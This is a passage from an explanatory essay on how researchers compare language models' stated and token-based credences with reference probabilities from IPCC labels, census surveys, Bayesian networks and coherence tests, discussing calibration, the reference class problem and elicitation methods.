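Without search, the best language model did worse than RoBERTa, a small model trained for this task. Most models chose labels that were too high on average, especially for statements with low or medium confidence. This is partly because a wrong label for a low-confidence statement can only be too high. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Llama 3 8B had an average difference of almost exactly zero, but it chose the wrong label for 59% of the statements.

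Lacombe and colleagues also let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer before answering. Beyond a modest amount of reasoning, its answers became more confident and less accurate. They conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning, citing the large improvement with web search. But the IPCC reports are freely available online, with the label printed at the end of each sentence. A model with web search may have found the sentence and read the label, which wouldn't show that it can judge evidence.

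These experiments test whether a model can predict the experts' label, not its own credence in the statement. A model could have a credence of 0.9 in a statement and correctly predict that the IPCC gives it medium confidence. To say that this credence is too high, we would have to turn "medium confidence" into a probability.

The IPCC once assigned probabilities to its confidence labels. Under the guidance for its fourth round of reports, published in 2007, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. In 2010 the IPCC dropped these figures and instructed authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. It has a separate scale for probabilities, on which "likely" means at least 66%. An author can use both scales in one sentence and write that a change is likely, with medium confidence. The claim is then that the change has a probability of at least 66%, and "medium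 confidence" describes the evidence for that claim.

Confidence in this sense doesn't follow the rules of probability. If there is hardly any research on whether storms in some region will become more frequent, an author could reasonably have low confidence that they will and low confidence that they won't. If "low confidence" meant a probability of 0.2, the two probabilities would add up to 0.4 instead of 1. The numbers from 0 to 3 also make the step from low to medium equal to the step from high to very high, which nothing in the IPCC's definitions supports.

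Lacombe and colleagues ran a similar test with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classification of 1,053 substances and other exposures. Its categories include "probably carcinogenic", "possibly carcinogenic" and "not classifiable". "Not classifiable" means that the evidence doesn't permit a judgment, so it has no natural place on a scale from unlikely to likely.

Testers can still use labels like these to check the order of a model's credences. If a model has less credence, on average, in the IPCC's high-confidence statements than in the IPCC's low-confidence ones, something is probably wrong. To turn the labels into reference probabilities, somebody would have to find out what share of the statements with each label prove correct, and many of the statements can't be checked yet because they are about the end of this century.

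## Taking references from surveys and Bayesian networks

Most of the references so far come from text. For many claims, we can instead count people or events. To check a model's credence that a 40-year-old American owns a home, we can look up the share of 40-year-old Americans who do. This avoids the reporting bias of text, because surveyors ask everyone in the sample the same question, however dull the answer. But the share describes a group, and the claim may be about one person.

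### Predicting incomes in the census

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 language models on the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Their software, *Folktexts*, turns each respondent's answers into a short description. In the main test, they list ten characteristics, such as age and sex, and ask the model whether the person's income was above $50,000. The test covers 160,000 people from the 2018 survey.

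They measured credences in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between answers A and B, and its credence in an answer is the token probability of that answer's letter divided by the sum for both letters, averaged over the two orders of the answers. In the numeric version, the model states a probability.

The table shows some of the results, with errors from 0 to 1. Cruz and colleagues calculated the calibration error by sorting the credences into ten bins and averaging the gaps between the mean credence in each bin and the share of people in it who earned more than $50,000. The squared error compares each credence with the label. "Tuned" models have had further training to follow users' instructions. XGBoost, a standard program for making predictions from tables, was trained on data from 1.5 million other respondents. I calculated the last row.

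| Model | Multiple choice: calibration error | Multiple choice: squared error | Numeric: calibration error | Numeric: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
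| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| A credence of 0.37 for everybody | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

In the last row, everyone gets the same credence, equal to the overall share of high earners. That share was about 37%, judging by the models that put almost everybody above $50,000, which were right 37% of the time. This constant credence is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly lower squared error than GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice answers. Yet GPT-4o mini's credences were clearly informative about incomes. In 85% of pairs of one high earner and one low earner, it gave the high earner the higher credence.

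Tuned models were generally overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 70B's average confidence in its preferred answer was 7 points below its accuracy before tuning and 22 points above it afterwards. Most tuned models were better calibrated when asked for a number.

The survey provides only labels, because each respondent either earned more than $50,000 or didn't. To estimate r, the probability of earning that much among people with the same ten characteristics, we need a fitted model such as XGBoost. In the numeric version, GPT-4o mini's squared error exceeds XGBoost's by 0.03. The average of (c − r)², where c is GPT-4o mini's credence, is at least this large, because r would have a squared error no higher than XGBoost's. The typical gap between c and r is therefore at least about 17 points, although GPT-4o mini's calibration error is only 5 points.

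The way a question is asked can also keep a model's answers from reflecting what it has learned. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, reports how 43 models answered 25 questions from the 2019 survey when the prompt didn't describe a respondent. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. Once this tendency was averaged out, most of them spread their probability almost evenly over the answers, even when asked whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. On average, their answers were no closer to the census than to an even split.

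### Rates for whole groups

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) compares models directly with population rates from ten US datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, crime and household finances. Of its 169 tasks, 75 are about how one thing varies with another, such as home ownership with age. The other 94 combine two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and education.

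For example, one question asks whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. If the tokens for "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, the model's credence in "yes" is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. In a second version, the model chooses its probability from 22 options: exactly 0%, exactly 100%, and 20 ranges of five points each.

The score for a task depends on the average distance between the model's probabilities and the real rates, weighted by the size of each group. An even split over the answers scores 0. For the tasks with several characteristics, always answering 0% or always answering 100% also scores 0 if it comes closer to the real rates than an even split does.

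Suppose two equally large groups own homes at rates of 30% and 70%. A guess of 50% is 20 points off for both groups. A model that answers 40% and 60% halves this error and scores 50 out of 100. A model that answers 10% and 90% is also 20 points off for both, so it scores 0, even though it correctly gives the second group the higher rate.

When Plečko and colleagues used the probabilities that openly available models assigned to the answers, the best models averaged 22 points on the simpler tasks and 17 on the others. When the models chose a probability instead, the best averages were 41 and 33. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, did better than the open models on a selection of 63 tasks. But giving every group the true average for the whole population scored 46 on the same selection, and all the models would score close to 0 if measured from that baseline. The comparison is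 demanding because nobody told the models the true average.

GPT-4.1 scored 0 on 11 tasks about health insurance, cigarettes and marijuana, and web search didn't raise its score on any of them.

Plečko and colleagues also tried to teach two smaller models the rates by training them on 2,500 short stories about people drawn from the drug-use survey. Neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks when choosing probabilities for groups defined by several characteristics. Models trained from scratch on contradictory mathematics had reproduced the proportions in their corpus far better, but their corpus included every problem with its competing solutions, whereas these two models would have had to combine many separate stories into a rate.

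### Probabilities from Bayesian networks

A survey gives rates only for the combinations of characteristics that somebody has counted, while a *Bayesian network* gives a probability to every combination in a compact form. The network consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each variable.

The smallest interesting network has two variables and one arrow, from smoking to lung cancer. In this invented example, 20% of people smoke, and the table for lung cancer has one row for smokers and one for everybody else:

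| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 15% | 85% |
| Non-smoker | 1% | 99% |

Multiplying along the arrow gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 that a person smokes and has lung cancer, and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 that a person has it without smoking. The overall probability of lung cancer is therefore 0.038. Among people with lung cancer, the share of smokers is 0.03/0.038, or 79%. With more variables, the rule is

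P(x₁, …, x_n) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x_n | parents of x_n),

where the parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it. All the probabilities come from one joint distribution, so they are always coherent.

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 80 published networks. Each model received the variables and arrows and was asked for the probability tables. In one version, the model estimated each probability in a row separately, and a program rescaled the answers to add up to 1, so 0.6 for "true" and 0.2 for "false" became 0.75 and 0.25. In the other, the model gave the whole row at once.

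To compare a model's table with the published one, Nafar and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If p is the published distribution and q the model's, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. It measures how much worse, in bits, someone who predicts with q will do on average than someone who predicts with p, if p is correct.

Suppose the published probability is 0.7. The next table shows the divergence for different credences.

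| Model's credence | Gap in points | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 29 | 1.12 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 7.09 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.7, but the second has almost twice the divergence. Any credence above about 0.86 has a larger divergence than 0.5. A model may therefore correctly rate the claim as more likely true than false and still score worse than a uniform guess, because the divergence penalizes it heavily for the 30% of cases where the claim is false. A credence of exactly 1 would have an infinite divergence, so Nafar and colleagues add 0.00000001 to every probability, which gives the 7.09 in the last row. Plečko and colleagues avoided the Kullback–Leibler divergence partly because it is sensitive to small probabilities.

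For a whole network, the divergence is the sum over all rows of all tables, with each row weighted by how often its conditions occur. In the smoking example, the row for smokers gets a weight of 0.2 and the row for non-smokers 0.8. A single bad row can still dominate the result. With 20 unconnected variables, each with a probability of 0.7, a uniform guess has a total divergence of 2.4 bits, while a model that gives the exact probability for 19 of them and is certain of the last has a total of 7.1 bits.

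The uniform guess was the best of the simple baselines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models without special training in reasoning had a lower median divergence than it with either version of the question. Estimating each probability separately usually worked better. Of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks whose probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 and worst on those with more even probabilities, which suggests that it was overconfident.

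Token probabilities did worse than random numbers, but Nafar and colleagues got them by asking for the *most probable* value of each variable. If "true" has a probability of 0.7, then "true" is the right answer to that question, and a model should give it with certainty. The high divergence therefore doesn't show that the model had a credence of 1 in the claim.

### Where the tables come from

Nafar and colleagues call the published tables "ground truth". The networks come from *bnRep*, a collection that Leonelli (2024) compiled from more than 150 academic publications. It records whether each network's probabilities came from data, established knowledge, experts, or a mixture of sources, or were invented for a test or demonstration. Nafar and colleagues report results by subject and table size, but not by where the probabilities came from.

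Where a table's probabilities come from determines what we can conclude when a model's credence differs from them. If they come from data, the model's credence may be wrong about the world. If they come from experts, the credence may only differ from those experts' opinions. If somebody made up a probability of 0.7 to demonstrate a method, a credence of 0.5 isn't wrong. Other collections also mix tables of different origins. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the widely used bnlearn repository as containing toy networks, networks designed by experts and networks derived from experiments.

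Even tables based on data can be unreliable in places. The table for a yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no parents has 32 rows. If 1,000 patients are spread evenly over them, each row has about 31 patients, and an estimated probability of 0.5 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Rare combinations may have no patients, so those rows have to be filled by other means. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) recommends that researchers who take probabilities from the literature list the publications, explain how they selected the numbers and state how much they trust them.

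### Statistics that nobody has published

The 80 networks are public, and Nafar and colleagues can't rule out that the language models saw them in training. A model that has memorised a table may match it without being able to estimate similar probabilities. Memorisation could also have affected the results of Plečko and colleagues. The models they tested did best on four datasets, and government websites publish the exact statistics for three of these. They found no sign of memorisation, but they tested for it indirectly, by checking whether scores were related to the entropy of the questions, which they used as a stand-in for whether a model had seen them.

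*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and Andreas) reduces the problem by calculating statistics that probably nobody has published. A program picks up to three conditions at random and computes an average for the people or companies that meet them, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The benchmark has 178 of these statistics, from a national health survey, job advertisements on Glassdoor and the company database PitchBook. A few are averages for a whole dataset, which could have been in a model's training data.

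The models give a distribution over possible values instead of a single estimate. Renda and colleagues compare the average of this distribution with an estimate from a small random sample of the same people or companies. The table shows how often o4-mini's average was closer to the true value than such an estimate typically would be.

| Data | Sample of 5 | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74% | 38% |
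| Glassdoor | 37% | 9% |
| PitchBook | 51% | 51% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that the models' estimates are about as informative as five observations. For PitchBook, sample size made no difference, perhaps because a few huge companies can dominate an average and a sample of 30 will often miss them. The models tended to overestimate in all three datasets.

The values treated as true also contain errors, because they come from finite samples. The program requires a minimum number of people and keeps a statistic only if it differs enough from the average for the whole dataset. In small groups, chance can produce such a difference, so this rule tends to select values that chance has exaggerated. A model with a perfect estimate for the underlying population would then seem wrong.

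When a statistic is a share, such as the share of a group with diabetes, it can serve as a reference probability for a random member of that group. Defining the group by randomly chosen conditions makes the share hard to memorise, but doesn't determine which group to use for a given person.

### Choosing the reference class

Suppose we know Arthur Green's age and income and want a reference for the claim that he owns a home. Suppose also that 30% of people his age own one, but 70% of people with both his age and income do. A model with a credence of 0.6 is 30 points too high by the first statistic and 10 points too low by the second. As in the birthplace example, both statistics are correct, and choosing between them is the *reference class problem*.

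It may seem to be a problem only for *frequentists*, who define probability as a share of a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it:

- On the *classical* interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so it depends on how we divide up the cases, as it did with the possible birthplaces.
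- On the *logical* interpretation, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, which depends on whether the evidence includes his income.
- On the *propensity* interpretation, it is the tendency of a situation to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which facts about Arthur belong to the situation.
- On the *subjectivist* interpretation, it is a person's credence. If credences should follow known frequencies, we still need to know which ones.

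Some versions avoid the problem. A subjectivist could require only that credences be coherent, which permits any credence from 0 to 1 that Arthur owns a home. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide what we believe and do. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees that calling the numbers credences doesn't help, since we would still need to know which facts should constrain them.

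The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which we have adequate data. Here, that means 70%. A good reason to prefer narrower classes is that they can lower the expected squared error. Suppose one in five people Arthur's age has an income like his, and 20% of the others own homes, which gives the overall rate of 30%. A credence of 0.3 for everybody has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Using 0.7 for the first group and 0.2 for the second lowers it to (0.2 × 0.21) + (0.8 × 0.16) = 0.17.

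But narrower classes contain fewer people. If the survey has 3,000 people of Arthur's age, the standard error of the 30% is less than one point. If only 20 of them have his income and 14 of those own a home, the standard error of the 70% is 10 points, and the 95% range is roughly 50% to 90%. A model with a credence of 0.85 is 15 points above this reference, but the survey gives little reason to call it wrong. Plečko and colleagues allow for sampling error by drawing new samples from each dataset and measuring how much the rates vary. They say a model gets a perfect score if its distance from the survey is within this variation, but their printed formula requires an exact match.

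If we keep adding characteristics, we eventually reach a class that contains only Arthur, where the rate is 0 or 1. We have to stop earlier, but we can't tell from the word "adequate" where. The rule also doesn't help when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose 70% of people of Arthur's age and income own a home, 20% of people his age in his city do, and no survey combines income and city. The rate for people in both classes could be above 70%, below 20% or anywhere between.

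A program such as XGBoost doesn't need many people with exactly the same characteristics, because it learns from similar people. Plečko and colleagues used a related program to estimate the rates for their tasks that involve several characteristics. This is another form of the pooling in the Wikidata reference. Instead of choosing a class, we choose the characteristics and the program, and we can test these choices by predicting many new cases and comparing the errors. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can therefore reduce the problem when we make many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for one individual.

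### From a rate to a named person

A rate also holds only for a particular place and time. The share of Americans with incomes above $50,000 changes with wages and prices. If it was 37% in 2018 and is 45% now (the second figure is invented), a credence of 0.45 is 0.08 too high for a 2018 respondent and correct for one today. Cruz and colleagues therefore say in every prompt that the survey was of US residents in 2018. The question about marijuana use at 16 gives neither a country nor a year, so a model that answers correctly for teenagers worldwide could still lose points.

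We also have to check what each survey counted. The data on home ownership come from a survey of household finances, and the share of households that own their home can differ from the share of adults who do. People may also give false answers, for example about drug use. If a model corrected for this, its credences would be more accurate but would differ more from the survey results.

Even a perfect rate for the right group answers a different question from the one about Arthur. Three numbers are easy to confuse:

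- the share of people with his age and income who own a home, which is 70%;
- a model's confidence in its estimate of that share, which might be high or low;
- its credence that Arthur himself owns a home.

One model might be almost certain that 70% of the group own homes, while another gives equal credence to 50% and 90%. Both should have a credence of 0.7 that a random member owns a home. The difference would affect this credence only if they learned about other members. After learning that one member owns a home, the first model should keep its credence for the next at about 0.7, while the second should raise it to (0.5² + 0.9²)/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.76.

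The 0.7 is a suitable reference for Arthur only if the model has no other information that bears on whether he owns a home. If it has information that he sold his house last month and now rents, a credence of 0.05 may be far better. Descriptions of anonymous respondents largely avoid this difficulty, because the experimenter decides what information the model gets about them. A name can add information, since the model may have been trained on text about the person, and even an unknown name can suggest age or background. An experimenter can measure this effect by asking the same question with the same age and income, once with the name and once without.

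## What a gap between model and reference shows

Suppose we settle on 0.70 as the reference for the claim that Arthur Green owns a home, and we measure a model's credence in it as 0.85. The model may be 15 points too confident. But the reference may also be too low, or our method of elicitation, the procedure that gets a number from the model, may have misread its credence. If c and r are the model's real credence and the correct reference, and ĉ and r̂ are the numbers we have, then

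ĉ − r̂ = (c − r) + (ĉ − c) − (r̂ − r).

The measured gap combines the true gap, c − r, with errors in the measured credence and the reference. For example, the measured gap might be 0.15. If the credence is measured exactly and the reference may be wrong by up to 0.10, the true gap is between 0.05 and 0.25. The model is too confident, but we can't tell whether slightly or badly. If the measured credence may also be wrong by up to 0.10, the true gap is between −0.05 and 0.35, so the model may even be too hesitant.

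When we test many claims, random errors in the references tend to cancel if we average the gaps with their signs, but not if we average their sizes. Against references that are typically off by 10 points, a flawless model would also seem to be typically off by 10 points. We can correct for this if we know how large the reference errors are and they are unrelated to the model's. For example, if the root-mean-square gap is 0.15 and the references have a root-mean-square error of 0.10, the model's own root-mean-square error is √(0.0225 − 0.01), or about 0.11. But averaging won't remove a mistake we make in every reference, such as counting copied sentences as independent.

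### Three readings of one model

It is harder to put limits on the error in the credence, because researchers disagree about what the number should measure. Take the invented chemist Morel again, and suppose we know that the reference for "Morel was born in Lyon" is exactly 0.70. We test one model in three ways:

- We ask whether Morel was born in Lyon, and divide the token probability of "yes" by the sum for "yes" and "no".
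- We give it the unfinished sentence "Morel was born in" and compare the token probabilities of "Lyon" and "Paris".
- We ask it to state a percentage.

The table shows a set of invented results.

| Method | Reading | Gap if the reference is 0.70 | Gap if the reference is between 0.60 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no tokens | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |
| Sentence completion | 0.90 | +0.20 | +0.10 to +0.30 |
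| Stated percentage | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0 to +0.20 |

The model is 15 points underconfident on the first reading and 20 points overconfident on the second. These results conflict even if the reference is uncertain by 0.10. The three readings average 0.75, but averaging them makes sense only if they all measure the same thing.

Different ways of measuring a real model's confidence can give different results too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got 91% right, and the confidence it stated with its answers was close to its accuracy. When they showed it each answer again and asked for the probability that it was true, the average was only 78%. Rewording this second question changed the two models' confidence by 4 to 8 points on average,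 although the answers stayed the same. The study illustrates the problem, but with only eight or nine wrong answers per model, it is too small to show how large the problem usually is.

Studies also differ on which method is best. Matta and colleagues asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking 1,500 factual questions, 16 times each. They measured how often each method gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one (chance is 50%). The share of repeated answers that agreed scored 83%, compared with 56% for stated confidence and 60% for the token probabilities of "true" and "false". In the trivia test, stated confidence scored 96% for DeepSeek Flash and 94% for Sonnet 5, while agreement between repeated answers was the worst method, at 77% and 79%. The two studies used different models and questions, and the trivia test compared each answer with only three others.

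### What counts as the model's credence

Keeling and Street doubt all the current methods of measuring models' credences, even assuming that models have them. The words of a model's answer are partly random, so a model that states 80% might state 70% on another try. We can ask many times and look at the distribution of answers, but this distribution depends on settings that the experimenter chooses, such as the *temperature* T, which replaces each token probability p with a number proportional to p^(1/T). If a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.7 and "Paris" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, it will answer "Lyon" 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 60% of the time at 2. Matta and colleagues used 0.5, which tends to exaggerate majorities.

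Keeling and Street suggest sampling from all possible tokens at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training. Even with these settings, they know of no mechanism that would make the share of answers match a credence. Some current models also don't allow these settings. For example, Meyer and colleagues could not set the temperature for Sonnet 5.

Token probabilities raise another difficulty, because they belong to words and credences belong to claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose a formula to connect the two. They add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent to a claim, such as "yes" and "sure", and do the same for dissent. The model's credence is then

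assent / (assent + dissent).

This formula leaves out every answer except "yes" and "no". Suppose we ask about Morel's birthplace and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.33, "no" 0.27, "probably" 0.30 and irrelevant words 0.10. Its credence is 0.33/0.60, or 0.55, as in the first row of the table. Keeling and Street reject essentially the same formula because words like "probably" also express an attitude to the claim. If we count "probably" as assent, the credence is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70, and the gap disappears. But "probably" is weaker than "yes", and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the strength of a word with its probability.

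Hofweber and colleagues leave out expressions of confidence such as "I am quite sure" so that they can check whether a model's wording matches its credence. They couldn't check this if the wording helped to determine the credence. This is a good reason to keep the two apart, but it doesn't show that 0.55 is the right number. They also limit their account to the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

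An evaluator can accept all these doubts and still compare the readings with a reference. Somebody who reads "80%" may act on it, whatever is going on inside the model, and if the reference is 70%, the advice was 10 points too high. Keeling and Street agree that for some practical purposes, it is enough for a model's numbers to be calibrated. But an evaluator who relies on this argument can draw conclusions only about the kind of output tested, so the stated 80% is no guide to the reading from the yes/no tokens.

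Even if we measure a credence correctly, a gap may not be a failing. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model trained only to predict text is neither rational nor irrational, even when its credences are incoherent. Such a model learns from writers who contradict one another, so it may have a credence above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation, and predicting text doesn't require it to be coherent. If developers then train the model to be truthful, its credences ought to be coherent, because moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate overall.

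They take a different view of Bayesian updating, which they think doesn't yet apply to language models because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. Editing a model changes it from outside, and the model hasn't learned anything in the ordinary sense. So if the edited model in the Wikidata experiment kept its credence of 0.51 that Arthur Green is an architect, it would not have failed to update. At most, its credences after the edit might be incoherent, which would be a fault only if the model had been trained for truthfulness.

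This position has two difficulties. First, human raters reward answers they believe are true, so training for truthfulness may be training to agree with the raters, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Second, a model's purpose matters little to someone who relies on its numbers. A person who bets at the odds of a purely predictive model can lose money on a credence of 0.9 that should have been 0.7, even if the model has no obligation to be right.

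### Predicting text, answering questions and estimating probabilities

Wagner and Abend argue instead that the three readings should differ, because each method gives the model a different task. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, but 80% of the texts about its tosses report heads (both figures are invented). A model that continues such texts should give "heads" a probability of 0.8. If we ask it to predict the next toss, it should always answer "heads", which is right 60% of the time. Answering "heads" in only 60% of cases would be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). We should expect 0.6 only if we ask for the probability of heads.

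By this argument, we should compare the 0.90 from sentence completion with how often people write that Morel was born in Lyon. The 0.55 from the yes/no tokens is a poor guide to her birthplace, since a model that always gives its best answer would have a token probability near 0 or 1. Only the stated 0.80 can be compared with a reference of 0.70. Wagner and Abend conclude that in many reports of overconfidence, researchers made a category error by comparing the probability that a model will give an answer with the probability that the answer is correct.

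This claim is too strong for some models. Suppose a model is trained on text full of quizzes whose answer keys are always right. If it can't determine whether a key will give Lyon or Paris, it predicts best by giving each city the probability that it is the correct answer. Its token probabilities after a quiz question would then be sensible credences. Wagner and Abend allow for such a case, in which writers know the outcome and always report it. Later training that rewards right answers can undo this by pushing the model towards its best guess. This fits the census experiment, in which Llama 3 70B became overconfident on multiple-choice questions only after it was tuned to follow instructions.

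Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they think better training could correct this, since a model that aims to be accurate has every reason to report the probability it believes. Keeling and Street would question whether the number reports a belief. They quote a warning from other researchers that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

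### One model, many authors

A more radical view is that a language model has no single set of beliefs to measure. It has learned to continue texts by millions of authors who disagree, and the prompt determines which of them it imitates. Suppose half the authors who might have written the prompt have a credence of 0.90 that Morel was born in Lyon, and the other half have a credence of 0.20. A model that predicts their answers well gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, which is the average across the authors but not the credence of any of them. If a few words added to the prompt suggest an author from the first group, the probability rises to 0.90, although the model has learned nothing new about Morel.

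On this view, the gap between 0.55 and 0.70 is evidence about the mixture and the prompt. Wagner and Abend make a related but more limited point about groups of people. They criticise researchers who call a model calibrated if it reproduces the proportions in which human annotators choose each label. A label chosen by 30% of annotators doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of being correct.

However, a mixture is still coherent if every author has coherent credences and the proportions of the mixture stay the same, because a weighted average of joint distributions is also a joint distribution. The averages can become incoherent if the proportions change from one question to the next. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends testing this by giving a model one role for a whole set of questions, such as a forecaster who estimates the chance of rain, and checking coherence within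 that role. It isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Many developers train their models to act as one particular assistant, and we can compare that assistant's credences with a reference even if the model could imitate others.

### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed losses

Tests of this kind need no reference probability. A set of bets that guarantees a loss, like de Finetti's, is called a *Dutch book*, and Andrews uses such bets to measure how incoherent a set of credences is. Suppose a model will accept any bet at odds that match its credences. An opponent looks for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit, while the stakes add up to at most $1. In symbols, the measure is

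L = max over b of min over w of Σ bᵢ(vᵢ(w) − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where pᵢ is the credence in claim i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and vᵢ(w) is 1 if the claim is true in the possible world w and 0 otherwise.

At most two of the three football claims can be true. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in each, the opponent stakes a third of a dollar against each claim and makes at least (2.7 − 2)/3 dollars, or about 23 cents. If a model has a credence of 0.55 that Morel was born in Lyon and 0.65 that she wasn't, the opponent stakes 50 cents against each claim and is sure to make (1.2 − 1)/2 dollars, or 10 cents. If the credences are coherent, L is zero.

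By a standard result for problems of this kind, we can make the set coherent by moving each credence by at most L, and no smaller limit is enough. Any coherent set of reference probabilities must therefore differ from at least one of the model's credences by L or more. If the model has a credence of 0.9 in each of the football claims, at least one of the three is wrong by at least 23 points, whichever coherent reference we choose, though we can't tell which one.

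A gap may also come from the way the credences were elicited. Matta and colleagues point out that an incoherent result shows only that the model's credences are incoherent, that the method measures them unfaithfully, or both. In their experiment, Qwen often gave several different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. When it then stated its confidence in each answer, the numbers should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by 5.1 on average because the model reported near certainty in almost every answer. The shares of its repeated answers did add up to 1, but shares do so by definition, so this is not evidence that the model's credences are coherent.

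Some apparent violations may be coherent. Matta and colleagues also used two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain book was born. They assumed that telling the model who the author was could only make it more confident in its best answer. Measured by agreement between repeated answers, the model's confidence fell in 31% of cases, which they count as incoherent. But suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that Morel wrote the book and is certain that she was born in Lyon. If we tell it that the author was someone it knows nothing about, a coherent model should become less confident in its best answer. Chance also produces some apparent violations, since a share of 0.7 estimated from 16 answers has a standard error of about 11 points.

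### Two routes to the same probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on problems whose correct probabilities he could calculate. In one of them, newspapers disagree about whether a textile factory will close, and the model sees how often each newspaper has been right in the past. It has to judge whether a certain newspaper is careful or careless, which nobody tells it. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The factory will close with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

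(0.258 × 0.114) + (0.742 × 0.374) = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He then compared a model's direct answer with the result of combining its other answers, which equals the direct answer if the model is coherent.

He measured differences in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 differ by 1.35 in log-odds. To separate real incoherence from the effects of wording, he worded some of the questions in three ways and estimated how much of the disagreement persisted. The table shows the average disagreement between the two routes, the persistent part, the average error of the direct answer, and the rank correlation between the sizes of the disagreement and the error.

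| Model | Disagreement | Persistent part | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

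(The persistent part can exceed the average disagreement because it is a root mean square, which gives more weight to a few large differences, and because it comes from a subset of the questions.)

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average disagreement, but most of GLM's varied with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it. Much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. This persistent part was clearly above zero for Gemini, DeepSeek, Haiku and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol. All seven models passed simpler tests, such as whether the probabilities of "careful" and "careless" add up to 1.

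In every model, larger disagreements went with larger errors. When the two routes differed by more than 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they differed by 0.1 or less. Potash calculated this from one wording of each question, so it shows that disagreement in general is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the part that persists across wordings is one.

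Some of this relationship is unavoidable, because two estimates of the same probability can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart. But the disagreement doesn't show which estimate is wrong. When Gemini's two routes differed by more than 0.5, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. The mix of problems probably contributes too, since disagreements and errors both tend to be larger in problems that use words like "usually" than in those that give every number.

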